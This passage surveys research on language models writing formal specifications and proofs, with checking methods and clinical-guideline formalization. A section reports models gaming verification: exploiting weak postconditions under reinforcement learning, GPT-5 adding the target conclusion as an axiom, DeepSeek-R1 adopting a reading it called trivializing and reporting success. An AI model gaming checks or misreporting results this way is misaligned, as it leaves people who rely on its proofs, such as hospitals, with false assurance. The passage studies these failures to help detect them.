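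FaithformBench can detect a translation error only if the error makes a true step refutable or a false step provable. A system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score, but its output would be useless. The prover also fails to settle some statements, and these do not count as errors. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that the translations are faithful, although a bad score is strong evidence that they are not.

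### Specifications for programs

A program's specification has to accept every correct result and reject every wrong one. In *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 wrote specifications that did this for 52.3% of the 189 small programming problems, the best result among the general-purpose models tested.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Verus-SpecGym*. They had six models write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The models could run the verifier and revise their work, with a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. The researchers then ran each specification on hidden examples that it should accept or reject. Many of these examples came from contestants who had designed inputs to break one another's programs.

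They illustrate the problem with the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification might require only that the number appears at the reported position. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, it would accept any of the three middle positions, so a program that always reported the last occurrence could pass verification.

| Model | Specifications that accept every valid example | Specifications that also reject every invalid one |
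|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The difference between the two columns matters most to someone who relies on a proof. For nearly 19% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that accepted everything it should but also something it shouldn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for under 5%. If such a specification accepts a wrong output, a verifier can certify a program that produces it.

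Many of the other failures are less dangerous. The three weakest models often wrote specifications that didn't compile, which can't mislead anyone, and a specification that is too strong usually makes the proof fail.

Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified incorrectly and in which every input had exactly one right answer. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them, so being able to write the code is poor evidence of being able to write the specification.

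These figures may be too low or too high for a hospital. The hidden examples can't cover every case, so some of the specifications that passed are probably wrong. Competition problems also define their inputs and outputs much more carefully than most hospital requirements do. On the other hand, Verus and its testing tools are unfamiliar to most models, and models newer than these six may handle them better.

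Agarwal and colleagues also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed on at least one example. Studies that use a language model as the judge may therefore miss a substantial share of errors, especially if the same model wrote the translations.

### What "verified" can mean

Some pipelines report only how often the verifier accepts their programs. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) argues that this figure mixes up three separate questions. The table applies these questions to a function that should return the largest number in a list.

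| Level | Question | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Does the verifier accept the program? | The function has no postcondition, so it can return any number |
| Binding | Does a postcondition refer to a separately written specification? | The specification requires only a result of 0 or more, so the function can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 |
| Fidelity | Does the specification accept right answers and reject wrong ones? | The specification is wrong in a case that no test covers |

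Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and software converts it to Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to make ten attempts at each of 164 simple programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition at all. Results were similar on two larger sets of problems, where 2.7% and 2.3% referred to a separate specification.

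These numbers are less serious than they look. The model probably copied the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition, and nothing else in the prompt asked for one. A proof also isn't vacuous just because it doesn't refer to a separate specification. For example, "the result equals 2 × x" is a complete postcondition for a function that doubles a number.

However, Dafny does not prove that a program returns the right answer if the program has no postcondition. It still checks other things, such as that the program finishes and never reads past the end of a list. The programs were mostly good, since 92.6% of the 1,640 passed ordinary tests. But the evidence that they gave the right answers came from those tests, and a buyer who saw only the 99.1% figure could easily think it came from the proofs.

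Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline rejects any proof that doesn't refer to a separate specification. They used it with the same model to write programs in Rust:

| Set of problems | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified programs that failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic programming tasks | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| Competition problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

These failures could come from a weak specification or from a fault in the conversion from Dafny to Rust, the software that ran the tests, or the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues did not trace individual failures to their causes, so 11.5% and 14.8% are not rates of translation error.

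A further check on the competition problems tested the specifications more directly, by comparing each precondition with a reference and running each postcondition on right and wrong answers. Of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed this check. The other programs were apparently right, but their specifications were not confirmed, so the proofs would give little protection if someone later introduced a bug. All these results come from Claude Opus 4.7 and may not hold for newer models.

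### Faulty reference answers

Researchers often score a specification by comparing it with one that an expert wrote, but experts make mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with human-written specifications in Lean. With help from three AI agents, they found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications. The team that built CLEVER reviewed and accepted every finding.

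In 48 of the 80, the writer made a mistake in expressing something in Lean. The most common mistake of this kind, in 15 problems, was to write "and" instead of "if ... then". For a pump, "if the reservoir is empty, the alarm sounds" would become "the reservoir is empty and the alarm sounds", which no pump with drug in its reservoir can satisfy. Most of the other errors were misreadings of the English description.

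Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faults. For 34 of the 81 problems with a faulty specification or supporting definition, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty version. This happened more often when the fault made the specification weaker.

The errors also distort the models' scores. CLEVER accepts a specification only if someone proves it equivalent to the reference. With guidance on matters such as unusual inputs, the Opus agent wrote specifications that it judged valid for 157 of the 161 problems, but it proved only 56 equivalent to the reference. Its failure rate was therefore 65% by CLEVER's standard but 2.5% by its own judgment, which Sosso and colleagues inspected and found reliable. GPT-5.4 (140 valid, 56 accepted) and Kimi K2.5 (123 valid, 42 accepted) showed the same pattern.

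In 13 of the mismatches, neither the agent nor the expert was mistaken, because the English had more than one defensible reading and they chose different ones. Conversely, a proof of equivalence can be misleading, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent.

Collections of mathematical theorems have similar faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections that researchers use to test AI provers. The checks produced 4,833 findings in roughly 10,000 statements, and 398 of those findings came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong.

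Neither number measures the share of faulty theorems. The versions overlap, so the same fault can be counted several times, and one statement can trigger several checks. Many findings are only warnings, such as that a statement divides by a number without ruling out zero. Half of the 398 certified problems come from one collection whose files contain axioms, which a prover can cite without proving them. The automatic checks also miss many errors of meaning, such as a dropped question or a condition that belongs in the theorem.

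These faults can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In the ProofNet collection, some statements were weaker than the original theorems and therefore easier to prove. The provers scored lower on a version that people had corrected.

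### Whether models weaken statements to get a proof

A model that writes both the specification and the program can make its task easier by writing a weaker specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that verification then covers only the properties the model included in the specification, and cites studies that found weakened specifications.

The incentive is strongest in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by rewarding success. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned its main reward when Dafny accepted its program. The model quickly settled on short, repetitive programs. Some of its training tasks had postconditions too weak to define the task, and others included a helper function that already computed the answer. The model learned to exploit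 these existing flaws. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a similar case, where a bug in older versions of Lean let a command report success without a proper proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

Weak statements can also accumulate without any incentive. Suppose a model translates 1,000 theorems, and 800 of the translations are faithful, 100 are too weak and 100 are false. If a prover can prove half of the faithful ones, all of the weak ones and none of the false ones, it produces 500 proofs. Weak statements then make up 20% of the proved theorems, up from 10% of the translations. Mohammad and Sheikh make the same point about their trivially true version of the theorem on maxima. They consider this kind of error the most likely in practice because the statement can still be proved, and they warn that other proofs may later build on such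 theorems.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case in which the AI prover Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for unfaithful translations that seemed deliberate. They define gaming as an unfaithful translation, whatever its cause, that allows a proof to succeed where a faithful translation would have made it fail. They gave 303 logic problems to two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem had premises and a possible conclusion in English. The model had to translate them into Lean, then prove the conclusion, disprove it, or report that it could do neither. In some runs, the researchers told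 the model which answer to prove. In others, they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut found no systematic gaming when the model did the whole task in one pass. If it could not prove the answer it had been given, it usually reported failure. They had Claude Opus 4.5 examine 124 wrong answers with valid Lean proofs, and it judged the translation faithful in 95. The hint may have had some effect, since the translation was unfaithful in 17 of the 49 wrong answers with the hint and 12 of the 75 without it, but these are small numbers.

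Splitting the task into two stages changed the result. The model first wrote the premises and conclusion in Lean, then had to prove the conclusion without changing either. GPT-5 added its own axioms in 107 of 909 runs (about 12%). In 59 cases, the added axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. GPT-5 tended to do this after earlier attempts had failed. In one case, it completed such a proof but reported that the answer was uncertain because the added axiom was illegitimate.

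DeepSeek-R1's errors were in the translation, and it almost never added axioms. In one problem, it wrote that a particular reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", used that reading anyway, and reported the conclusion as true.

Lahiri's experiment, in which an agent "proved" 98% of a set of buggy programs correct, seems to contradict the logic study's finding of no systematic gaming. The results may differ because a formal model of a program has many details and assumptions that an agent can change until a proof succeeds, while a logic problem has only a few short premises. The logic study also covers only two models, and its judge missed at least one error, when DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

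For a buyer, whether anyone can detect a weakened statement matters more than why the model weakened it. Comparing the final file with a copy saved before the proof began would reveal every axiom that GPT-5 added, but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, because they were already in the saved copy.

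## Checking a formal specification against what was meant

Finding a mistranslation that predates the proof requires comparing the specification with what people meant. No program can do that completely, because part of what they meant was never written down, but several checks each catch some errors. It makes sense to run them roughly in order of effort, starting with those that need only a solver and ending with those that need the time of the people who own the requirement.

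Hall and Eiers combined most of these checks in a tool called VERIMED and tried it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine. The machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and waste passes from the blood through a membrane into a fluid called dialysate. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements into formulas for an SMT solver. All the formulas used the same list of 85 variables, such as the temperature of the dialysate and whether the alarm is on.

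### Four queries for a solver

Most safety requirements have the form "if p, then q". Let C stand for background facts, such as that no flow rate is negative, and let M stand for C together with all the requirements. VERIMED runs the four queries in the table. An "unsat" result from any of these queries signals a possible problem, whereas in a proof it is usually the result an engineer hopes for.

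| Check | Query | Meaning of "unsat" | Example of a pump rule with this problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M | Nothing satisfies all the requirements | The pump always runs at 5 ml/hr, and it always runs at 1 ml/hr |
| Vacuousness | C and p | The condition can never hold | If the flow is below 1 and above 10 ml/hr, the alarm sounds |
| Violatability | C and p and not q | No pump could break the rule | The remaining allowance is never negative, where subtraction stops at zero |
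| Redundancy | M without this rule, and p and not q | The other rules already enforce this one | No more than 10 mg in any clock hour, where another rule sets the same limit for every sixty-minute period |

(A rule with no condition skips the vacuousness check, and p drops out of the other queries.)

The order matters because one fault can trigger several of these results. If two requirements contradict each other, the redundancy query returns "unsat" for every other requirement, because nothing satisfies the set that remains. If a rule's condition can never hold, nothing can break the rule, so the violatability query returns "unsat" too. For a contradiction, the solver can return an "unsat core", a set of conflicting requirements that engineers can use to find the problem.

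The hemodialysis requirements were consistent, every condition could occur, and every rule could be broken, but two rules were redundant. One makes the machine keep dialysate away from the membrane if the fluid's conductivity, which reflects its salt content, leaves the permitted range. Another requirement is that the conductivity must stay between 12.5 and 16.0 millisiemens per centimeter. The solver treats this requirement as true in every possible state, so the protective rule never applies. But the protective rule exists for cases where something breaks and the conductivity does leave the range. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to check the rule, not as proof of a mistake.

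All four checks can miss a contradiction that arises only in certain situations. One example is the conflict in the Kansas State pump requirements, where a low-flow warning must both cut the flow to 0 or 1 ml/hr and leave it at the background rate. Even if that rate is 5 ml/hr, the three rules involved are consistent, because the pump can satisfy them all as long as no warning occurs. Each condition is possible given the background facts alone, a pump could break each rule, and no two of the rules imply the third. An extra query finds the problem:

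M and p

This checks whether the condition can occur while every requirement holds. For the low-flow warning, the solver returns "unsat", meaning it cannot. Engineers should first fix the settings at ordinary values, because with a background rate of 1 ml/hr the rules happen to agree and the solver would return "sat".

None of these queries can detect a wrong number or a wrong action if the result is still logically possible. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements and put them into the set one at a time, and the set remained consistent every time. One original rule requires the machine to disconnect the dialysate and sound an alarm if the temperature falls below 33°C. The faulty version requires the opposite, and the solver found no contradiction.

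### Translating the requirement again

A wrong number may show up if someone translates the same sentence again without seeing the earlier formula. Given two translations, A and B, the solver can check whether they mean the same thing:

- C and A and not B
- C and B and not A

If both queries return "unsat", the formulas agree in every case consistent with the background facts. If either returns "sat", the solver gives a case that one formula allows and the other forbids.

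VERIMED had the language model translate each requirement five times, at a setting that makes its output vary. Twelve of the 64 requirements produced conflicting formulas. One was that the dialysate temperature "must be within 33 to 40°C", which leaves the end points unclear. Hall and Eiers illustrate the problem with three versions, where T is the temperature:

| Formula | Exactly 33°C | Exactly 40°C |
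|---|---|---|
| 33 < T < 40 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 33 < T ≤ 40 | Forbidden | Allowed |

To compare the top two, the solver looks for a temperature that satisfies 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 but not 33 < T < 40, and returns 33 or 40. The reverse query returns "unsat" because every temperature that satisfies the top formula, 33 < T < 40, also satisfies the other. An engineer who cannot read either formula can still decide whether the machine should accept exactly 33°C.

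Two other requirements set the amount of air in the blood line that counts as dangerous. The limit is 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min", so at exactly 200 mL/min both could apply. The translations disagreed at that flow rate too.

VERIMED passes each disputed case to a language model, which rewrites the English until the translations agree. Afterward, none of the 64 requirements produced conflicting formulas, but some of the rewriting had changed the meaning. In the temperature rule, the model added "inclusive", which settles whether the end points are allowed, but it also changed "parameter" to "setting". A machine set to 37°C would satisfy the new rule even if a faulty heater warmed the fluid to 43°C. The model also dropped the volume from a requirement that a pump deliver anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". VERIMED shows the final wording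 to the user, who would have to notice such changes.

### Misreadings that every translation shares

Agreement between translations is reassuring only if they are unlikely to share the same mistake. Suppose a language model interprets "any hour" as an hour on the clock nine times out of ten, but the hospital means any sixty minutes. The chance that all five translations are wrong in the same way is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the check would miss the mistake more often than not. Using twenty translations would reduce that chance to about 12%. If the model always interprets the phrase that way, adding translations won't help. A live service that translates each question several times and answers only when the translations agree has the same weakness.

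Using different models or different people helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. But several translators are likely to misread the same difficult sentence, just as separately written versions of a program fail on the same difficult inputs. Two engineers who have never worked on a ward may both overlook that a nurse primes the pump before connecting the patient.

Translators can also make the same error because they use the same set of variables. VERIMED's variables describe the machine at a single moment, so a requirement that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped" becomes a statement about its present state. Five translations could agree even though none of them rules out the pump restarting a minute later. A reviewer should check the list of variables before the formulas, since an omission there affects every formula.

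### Translating back into ordinary language

In a round trip, a model translates the formula into English, then translates the English back into a new formula without seeing the old one. The solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. All 64 hemodialysis requirements passed. Hall and Eiers also tried 144 requirements for an open-source PCA pump. At first 135 passed, and the other nine passed after one round of repairs. The failures included confused alarm codes and missing "else" branches, which state what to do when a condition doesn't hold.

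These results are less impressive than they sound, because the test starts from the formula and never returns to the original sentence. If the first translation turned 40°C into 400°C, an accurate translator would write "400°C" in English and then 400 in the new formula, so the two formulas would match. If the two later translations were always perfect, every formula would pass, however wrong it was. The round trip is still useful because sentences that are hard for a model to translate in one direction are often hard for it again, so a failure suggests that the first formula should be rechecked.

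In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tested roundtrip verification and repair on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. Between 45% and 66% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the legal code. When a rule failed, a language model judged which translation step had gone wrong, and another call repaired that step and redid the later ones, up to three times. With GPT-5.2 translating and Claude finding the faulty step, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed after repair.

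As a separate check, a smaller language model compared each original rule with its English back-translation. Across all the experiments, it classified the two as contradictory or unrelated for 28% of the rules that failed the round trip and 16% of those that passed. Passing is therefore fairly weak evidence of a faithful translation. The smaller model also makes mistakes with legal language, so neither percentage is a true error rate. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a rule passes if both formulas leave out the same condition.

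The improvement from repairs needs similar caution. On the traffic rules, Claude blamed one of the two later steps in about three-quarters of its diagnoses of its own translations. Repairing those steps doesn't change the first formula, which is the one a user would rely on. Much of the rise in the pass rate may therefore come from a more accurate test rather than from better formulas. The 26 rules that no repair method fixed are perhaps more informative. They typically had nested conditions, exceptions, thresholds that depend on another quantity, or concepts missing from the vocabulary.

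Another approach is to compare the back-translation with the original requirement. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model describes a specification in English without seeing the requirement, and another decides whether the two English texts mean the same thing. In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list. The specification instead called for removing the last element, and a program that did so would pass verification. The back-translation described a list with "all elements except the last one", which made the error easy to see.

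The tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications when Amster and colleagues gave the first model the requirement, because its descriptions shifted toward what the requirement implied. They built a benchmark of 3,234 pairs, about a third of which were harmless rewrites, so that a model could not score well just by detecting that a formula had been edited. Their tool caught 94.5% of the faulty Dafny specifications, all of which pass Dafny's own verifier.

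For Lean, the choice of method involves a trade-off:

| Method | Faulty Lean statements caught | Faithful Lean statements wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One model sees the requirement and the formula, with a checklist | 95.9% | About 30% |
| Blind back-translation, then comparison | 88.4% | About 13% |

A hospital more worried about missed errors than extra review might prefer the method that flags more formulas. The benefit of back-translation also depends on the model. In a variant where the judge also saw the formula, weaker models improved a lot, but the strongest one tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did about as well with a single call and the checklist. An earlier study, Mathesis, found direct comparison more accurate than back-translation.

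An English back-translation can also repeat the ambiguity that caused the error. A model might describe the clock-hour formula as "no more than 10 mg in any hour". That matches the doctor's sentence word for word, although the doctor meant any sixty minutes. The instructions for back-translation should therefore require exact boundaries and an example, such as whether the rule allows 10 mg at 9:55 and another 10 mg at 10:05.

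### Introducing errors on purpose

Mutation testing introduces deliberate mistakes to see whether the checks detect them. Hall and Eiers created 256 faulty requirements with the kinds of fault that appear in reports to the FDA about hemodialysis machines. The solver compared each one with the original and found a difference in 249 cases (97.3%).

| Fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| The machine no longer responds to a false-alarm trigger | 64 of 64 |
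| A condition for changing mode is missing | 63 of 64 |
| A value is wrong | 62 of 64 |
| A limit is wrong | 60 of 64 |

If changing a requirement doesn't change its formula, the formula fails to express something in the requirement. In the separate test, VERIMED missed one of the 64 handwritten faults because its variables could not express the difference.

VERIMED's 97.3% detection rate comes from tests that each compared a faulty version with an original that Hall and Eiers treated as correct. On a real project, the engineer has only one version and does not know whether it is faulty, so the rate does not measure the share of real translation errors that VERIMED would find. A high detection rate shows that the formulas are sensitive to changes in the requirements, but not that they were right to begin with.

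Engineers can also deliberately add a mistake to the program and run the verifier again. If the pump's code stops counting each bolus after 50 minutes instead of 60 and the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak to enforce the time window. Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification this way. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because it may only need new hints to fit the changed code. This method also won't reveal a requirement that everyone has forgotten, because nobody will think to break that feature.

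### Examples to accept and reject

A specification should give the right verdict on concrete examples. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) uses three kinds:

- a valid input with a correct output, which the specification should accept;
- an invalid input, which the precondition should reject;
- a valid input with a wrong output, which the postcondition should reject.

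Testing a specification requires incorrect outputs as well as correct ones. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a postcondition consisting only of "true" accepts every correct output, so it gets a perfect score unless it is also tested on incorrect ones.

A solver can run this check by adding an example to the formula. It should return "sat" for an acceptable example and "unsat" for an unacceptable one. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), Raza and Milic-Frayling had GPT-4 write one example of each kind for every condition in a logic puzzle. In one puzzle, the technician Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty formula required only that there be at least one type they do not both repair. In the unacceptable example, both of them repaired televisions. The solver exposed the error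 by returning "sat", because there could still be another type, such as radios, that they did not both repair.

On law school admission questions, 21.7% of GPT-4's translations passed every check. When a translation passed, the answer was right 94% of the time, or 100% after Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected mistakes in the dataset. The method is cautious and leaves most questions for a person to check. It also relies on the model to write good examples, but a model that misunderstands a sentence may write examples that fit its misunderstanding.

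In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale. They built a tool called Post2Exe to check their specifications for 1,006 competition problems. It converts a postcondition into an ordinary program that takes an input and an output and reports whether the postcondition accepts them. They obtained wrong outputs by having a language model write plausible but flawed solutions, making small automatic changes to correct programs, and altering correct answers directly. The median problem had about 270 correct outputs and 2,600 wrong ones.

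Experts had already reviewed these specifications, yet Post2Exe found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong output. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8, which cannot exist in any list. Xie and colleagues fixed the postcondition by requiring each position to be either −1 or at least 0.

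Post2Exe could convert only 85% of the postconditions. A condition such as "for every whole number" may cover infinitely many cases, so a program cannot try them all. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, met similar limits when they rewrote the benchmark's specifications for Lean. The test suites could validate 658 of the 1,007 specifications in the version they used. An AI agent reviewed the rest, some only by sampling, because the tests were missing, could not finish or were inconclusive. The reviews found no errors, but they are weaker evidence than the tests.

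Even when a specification can be run on every example, poorly chosen examples can miss errors. *VerusEval* (2026) describes a specification for a function that should return a shortest list from a given collection. The specification fixed the length of the result but did not require the list to come from the collection. Testers who tried only lists of the wrong length would have missed this error. Similarly, engineers who tested the Airbus logic only with landings on both main legs would have approved its definition of "on the ground".

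### Answers checked against the model

Once a specification exists, people may use it to check other things, including a language model's answers. Hall and Eiers wrote 65 questions that each describe the state of a hemodialysis machine and ask what it must do. For a state s and an answer a, the solver ran this query:

M and s and not a

If the result was "unsat", the answer followed from the requirements and VERIMED accepted it. Otherwise the model could try again, up to five times. The four versions of the experiment differed in the information the model received after a rejection.

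| Feedback after a rejected answer | Answers accepted in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message to try again | 58.5% |
| The requirements that the answer violated | 80.0% |
| Those requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

In every version, about half of the first attempts succeeded, so the difference came from the feedback. Counterexamples helped most, because each one showed the model a specific state in which its answer failed.

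Hall and Eiers call the 98.5% "verified accuracy", but "verified" means only that an answer follows from M, the formal model that the language model generated. The solver did not compare the answers with a doctor's judgment or with the original English. If M contained a limit of 45°C instead of 40°C, the counterexamples would lead the language model to replace right answers with wrong ones, and the score would still rise.

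The redundant conductivity rule creates another problem. If a user asks what the machine must do when the conductivity is too high, no case can satisfy both M and s, because M rules out that state. The query then returns "unsat" for every answer, so VERIMED would accept even "do nothing". A system should check that M and s are compatible before it accepts any answer. This check would catch the problem, but it would not catch a wrong limit.

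### Review by the people who own the requirement

Only people can judge whether a requirement expresses what they want. Careful reading finds errors. Amster and colleagues report that the team behind a benchmark for verified programming read its specifications by hand and judged about a tenth of them too weak and another sixth poorly translated. But that team could read the formal languages, which most doctors, nurses and bank managers cannot. Even experts miss errors. The three reviewers who graded the same faulty statement about matrices gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

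Lahiri suggests that users check concrete tests instead of formulas. A doctor can say whether two 10 mg doses given ten minutes apart are acceptable, and clinicians can similarly check formal quality indicators against patient cases. The most useful cases are those where two plausible formulas give different results, and a solver can find them when the formulas are simple enough.

For richer languages such as Lean, somebody has to construct the case and prove that it separates the two meanings. *Counterexample-Carrying FormalRx* tested whether language models could do this. Under the strictest scoring, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on only 13 of 204 examples. Giving models Lean's error messages helped them write proofs that Lean accepted, but did not help them identify which meaning was intended. Newer models may do better.

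GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, built *PDD Kit* with Microsoft Research to organize software development around this kind of review, and published the prototype in November 2026. An AI assistant reads the existing code and asks the team what the new software should do in cases that the plan leaves open. It records the answers in plain language in an "intent artifact", which two reviewers must approve. The assistant then translates what it can into a Verus specification, and an AI agent writes code that Verus must prove correct. Tests cover the parts that a proof can't, such as a user interface or another company's library. If the specification contains a contradiction, the team decides how to resolve it.

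GitHub Next designed this process partly to prevent what it calls "vibe verification", where a model writes a specification so weak that the proof means almost nothing. Team members spend their time on what the software should do, and each result has a label showing whether it rests on a proof or on tests. This seems a sensible division of labor, but GitHub Next has not measured whether it saves time or prevents errors. Its chart of how people's hours would shift is only illustrative.

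Approving the plain-language version also leaves the translation into Verus unchecked, unless someone applies the other methods to it. A plain-language sentence can look complete when it isn't. GitHub Next's example is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is a digital pass that gives its holder an administrator's powers. Two reviewers could easily approve that sentence, and a program could provably obey it, even if an employee who lost administrator status last week can still use a token issued the week before.

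## Turning clinical guidelines into formal rules

A clinical guideline also looks complete to the people who wrote it. It recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition and relies on trained doctors to fill the gaps. A hospital that turns a guideline into software rules has to fill those gaps in advance. It does this once and then applies the rules to thousands of patients, so a slow, careful translation is worth the time, but a mistake can affect every patient the rule covers.

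### From recommendations to rules

Researchers have been developing formal languages for clinical guidelines for decades. Böckmann and Heiden (2013), in *Extracting and transforming clinical guidelines into pathway models*, sort the best known by type. Arden Syntax expresses a guideline as if-then rules, such as the conditions for an alert. PROforma is based on formal logic. GLIF and Asbru describe a guideline as a network of tasks, with conditions for moving from one to the next. Asbru can also record what each treatment should achieve and by when, and these goals can serve as properties to prove. With any of these languages, a person still has to decide what the original text means.

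Böckmann and Heiden divide the work into three steps. A team of doctors, nurses and other staff first marks the recommendations in the text and labels each one, for example as an examination or a medication. The team then fills in a form with the codes and details that a computer needs. Finally, it puts the activities in order and adds times and responsibilities. One guideline recommends a "baseline" bone-density scan for patients with early invasive breast cancer, so the team has to decide how soon after diagnosis a scan must take place to count as a baseline. Other guidelines recommend a drug without giving a dose, so the team supplies one, and comparing the rule with the guideline can't show whether that dose is right.

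Guidelines also omit what every doctor knows. In *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues (2010) worked on five French guidelines related to heart disease risk, for software that critiques doctors' prescriptions. Guidelines don't explain that a doctor can lower the dose of a drug that causes side effects, but the software needs this information. They wrote eight general rules for such knowledge, some of which needed exceptions. For example, doctors can't lower the dose of bupropion, which helps people stop smoking, because it works only within a narrow dose range.

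One sentence can also produce several rules. Suppose a guideline recommends metformin as the first treatment for type 2 diabetes and an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor (AGI) as the second. The software then needs three criticisms: one for prescribing an AGI too early, one for starting with some other drug, and one for turning to some other drug after metformin. The rules must also define "second" to mean that the patient can't take metformin or that it did not work well enough, and somebody has to decide what blood-sugar level counts as "well enough".

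Lamy and colleagues tested their system on more than 2,000 cases. For most of the guidelines, they also ran it on nearly every combination of a few chosen values, such as ages of 14, 18, 35 and 75, and compared its behavior with the text. This covers many unusual combinations but can miss errors at values that weren't chosen. If a guideline applied from age 65 and the rule used "over 65", the software would still give the right answer at all four ages.

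Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have several. A guideline for heart disease may recommend a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, while one for asthma warns against it. A solver finds the conflict only if someone asks about a patient with both diseases. A clinician then has to decide which rule takes priority, or what to prescribe instead.

### A breathing limit, from text to rule

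Quality indicators resemble guidelines, but hospitals use them to measure how often care follows good practice. *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine* (von Dincklage, Bublitz and colleagues, 2025) translates the indicators for German intensive care units into a format that software can read. One indicator limits tidal volume, the amount of air a ventilator delivers with each breath, because large breaths can injure damaged lungs. It covers intensive care patients with "severe lung failure" and "invasive ventilation", and sets the limit at "≤6-7 mL/kg".

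In the final version, "severe lung failure" became severe acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) with an oxygenation index below 100. This index is the pressure of oxygen in the patient's arteries divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, so a lower number means worse lungs. For every patient p and time t, the rule is:

(icu(p, t) and ventilated(p, t) and ards(p, t) and index(p, t) < 100) ⇒ volume(p, t) ≤ 6 × ideal_weight(p)

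The table marks the judgements that a clinician has to make along the way.

| Original text | Formal version | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care patient | Codes for an intensive care stay | Does a patient count while waiting elsewhere for a bed? |
| Severe lung failure | Severe ARDS with an index below 100 | Which diseases count, and how bad must the lungs be? |
| Invasive ventilation | A code for invasive ventilation | Does a patient count who breathes unaided for part of the day? |
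| 6-7 mL | 6 mL | Which end of the range is the limit? |
| Per kilogram | Per kilogram of ideal body weight | Should the limit depend on actual or ideal weight? |
| No time given | Applies continuously | How long does a blood test remain valid, and does one large breath break the rule? |
| No exceptions given | No exceptions | Do some patients need larger breaths? |

The choice of weight makes the largest difference. Lungs don't grow when a person gains fat, so the final version calculates ideal weight from height and sex. A man 170 cm tall has an ideal weight of about 66 kg, which gives a limit of 396 mL. If he actually weighs 110 kg and the software uses that figure, the limit rises to 660 mL, or 10 mL per kilogram of ideal weight. Choosing 7 mL per kilogram instead of 6 would raise the limit only to 462 mL.

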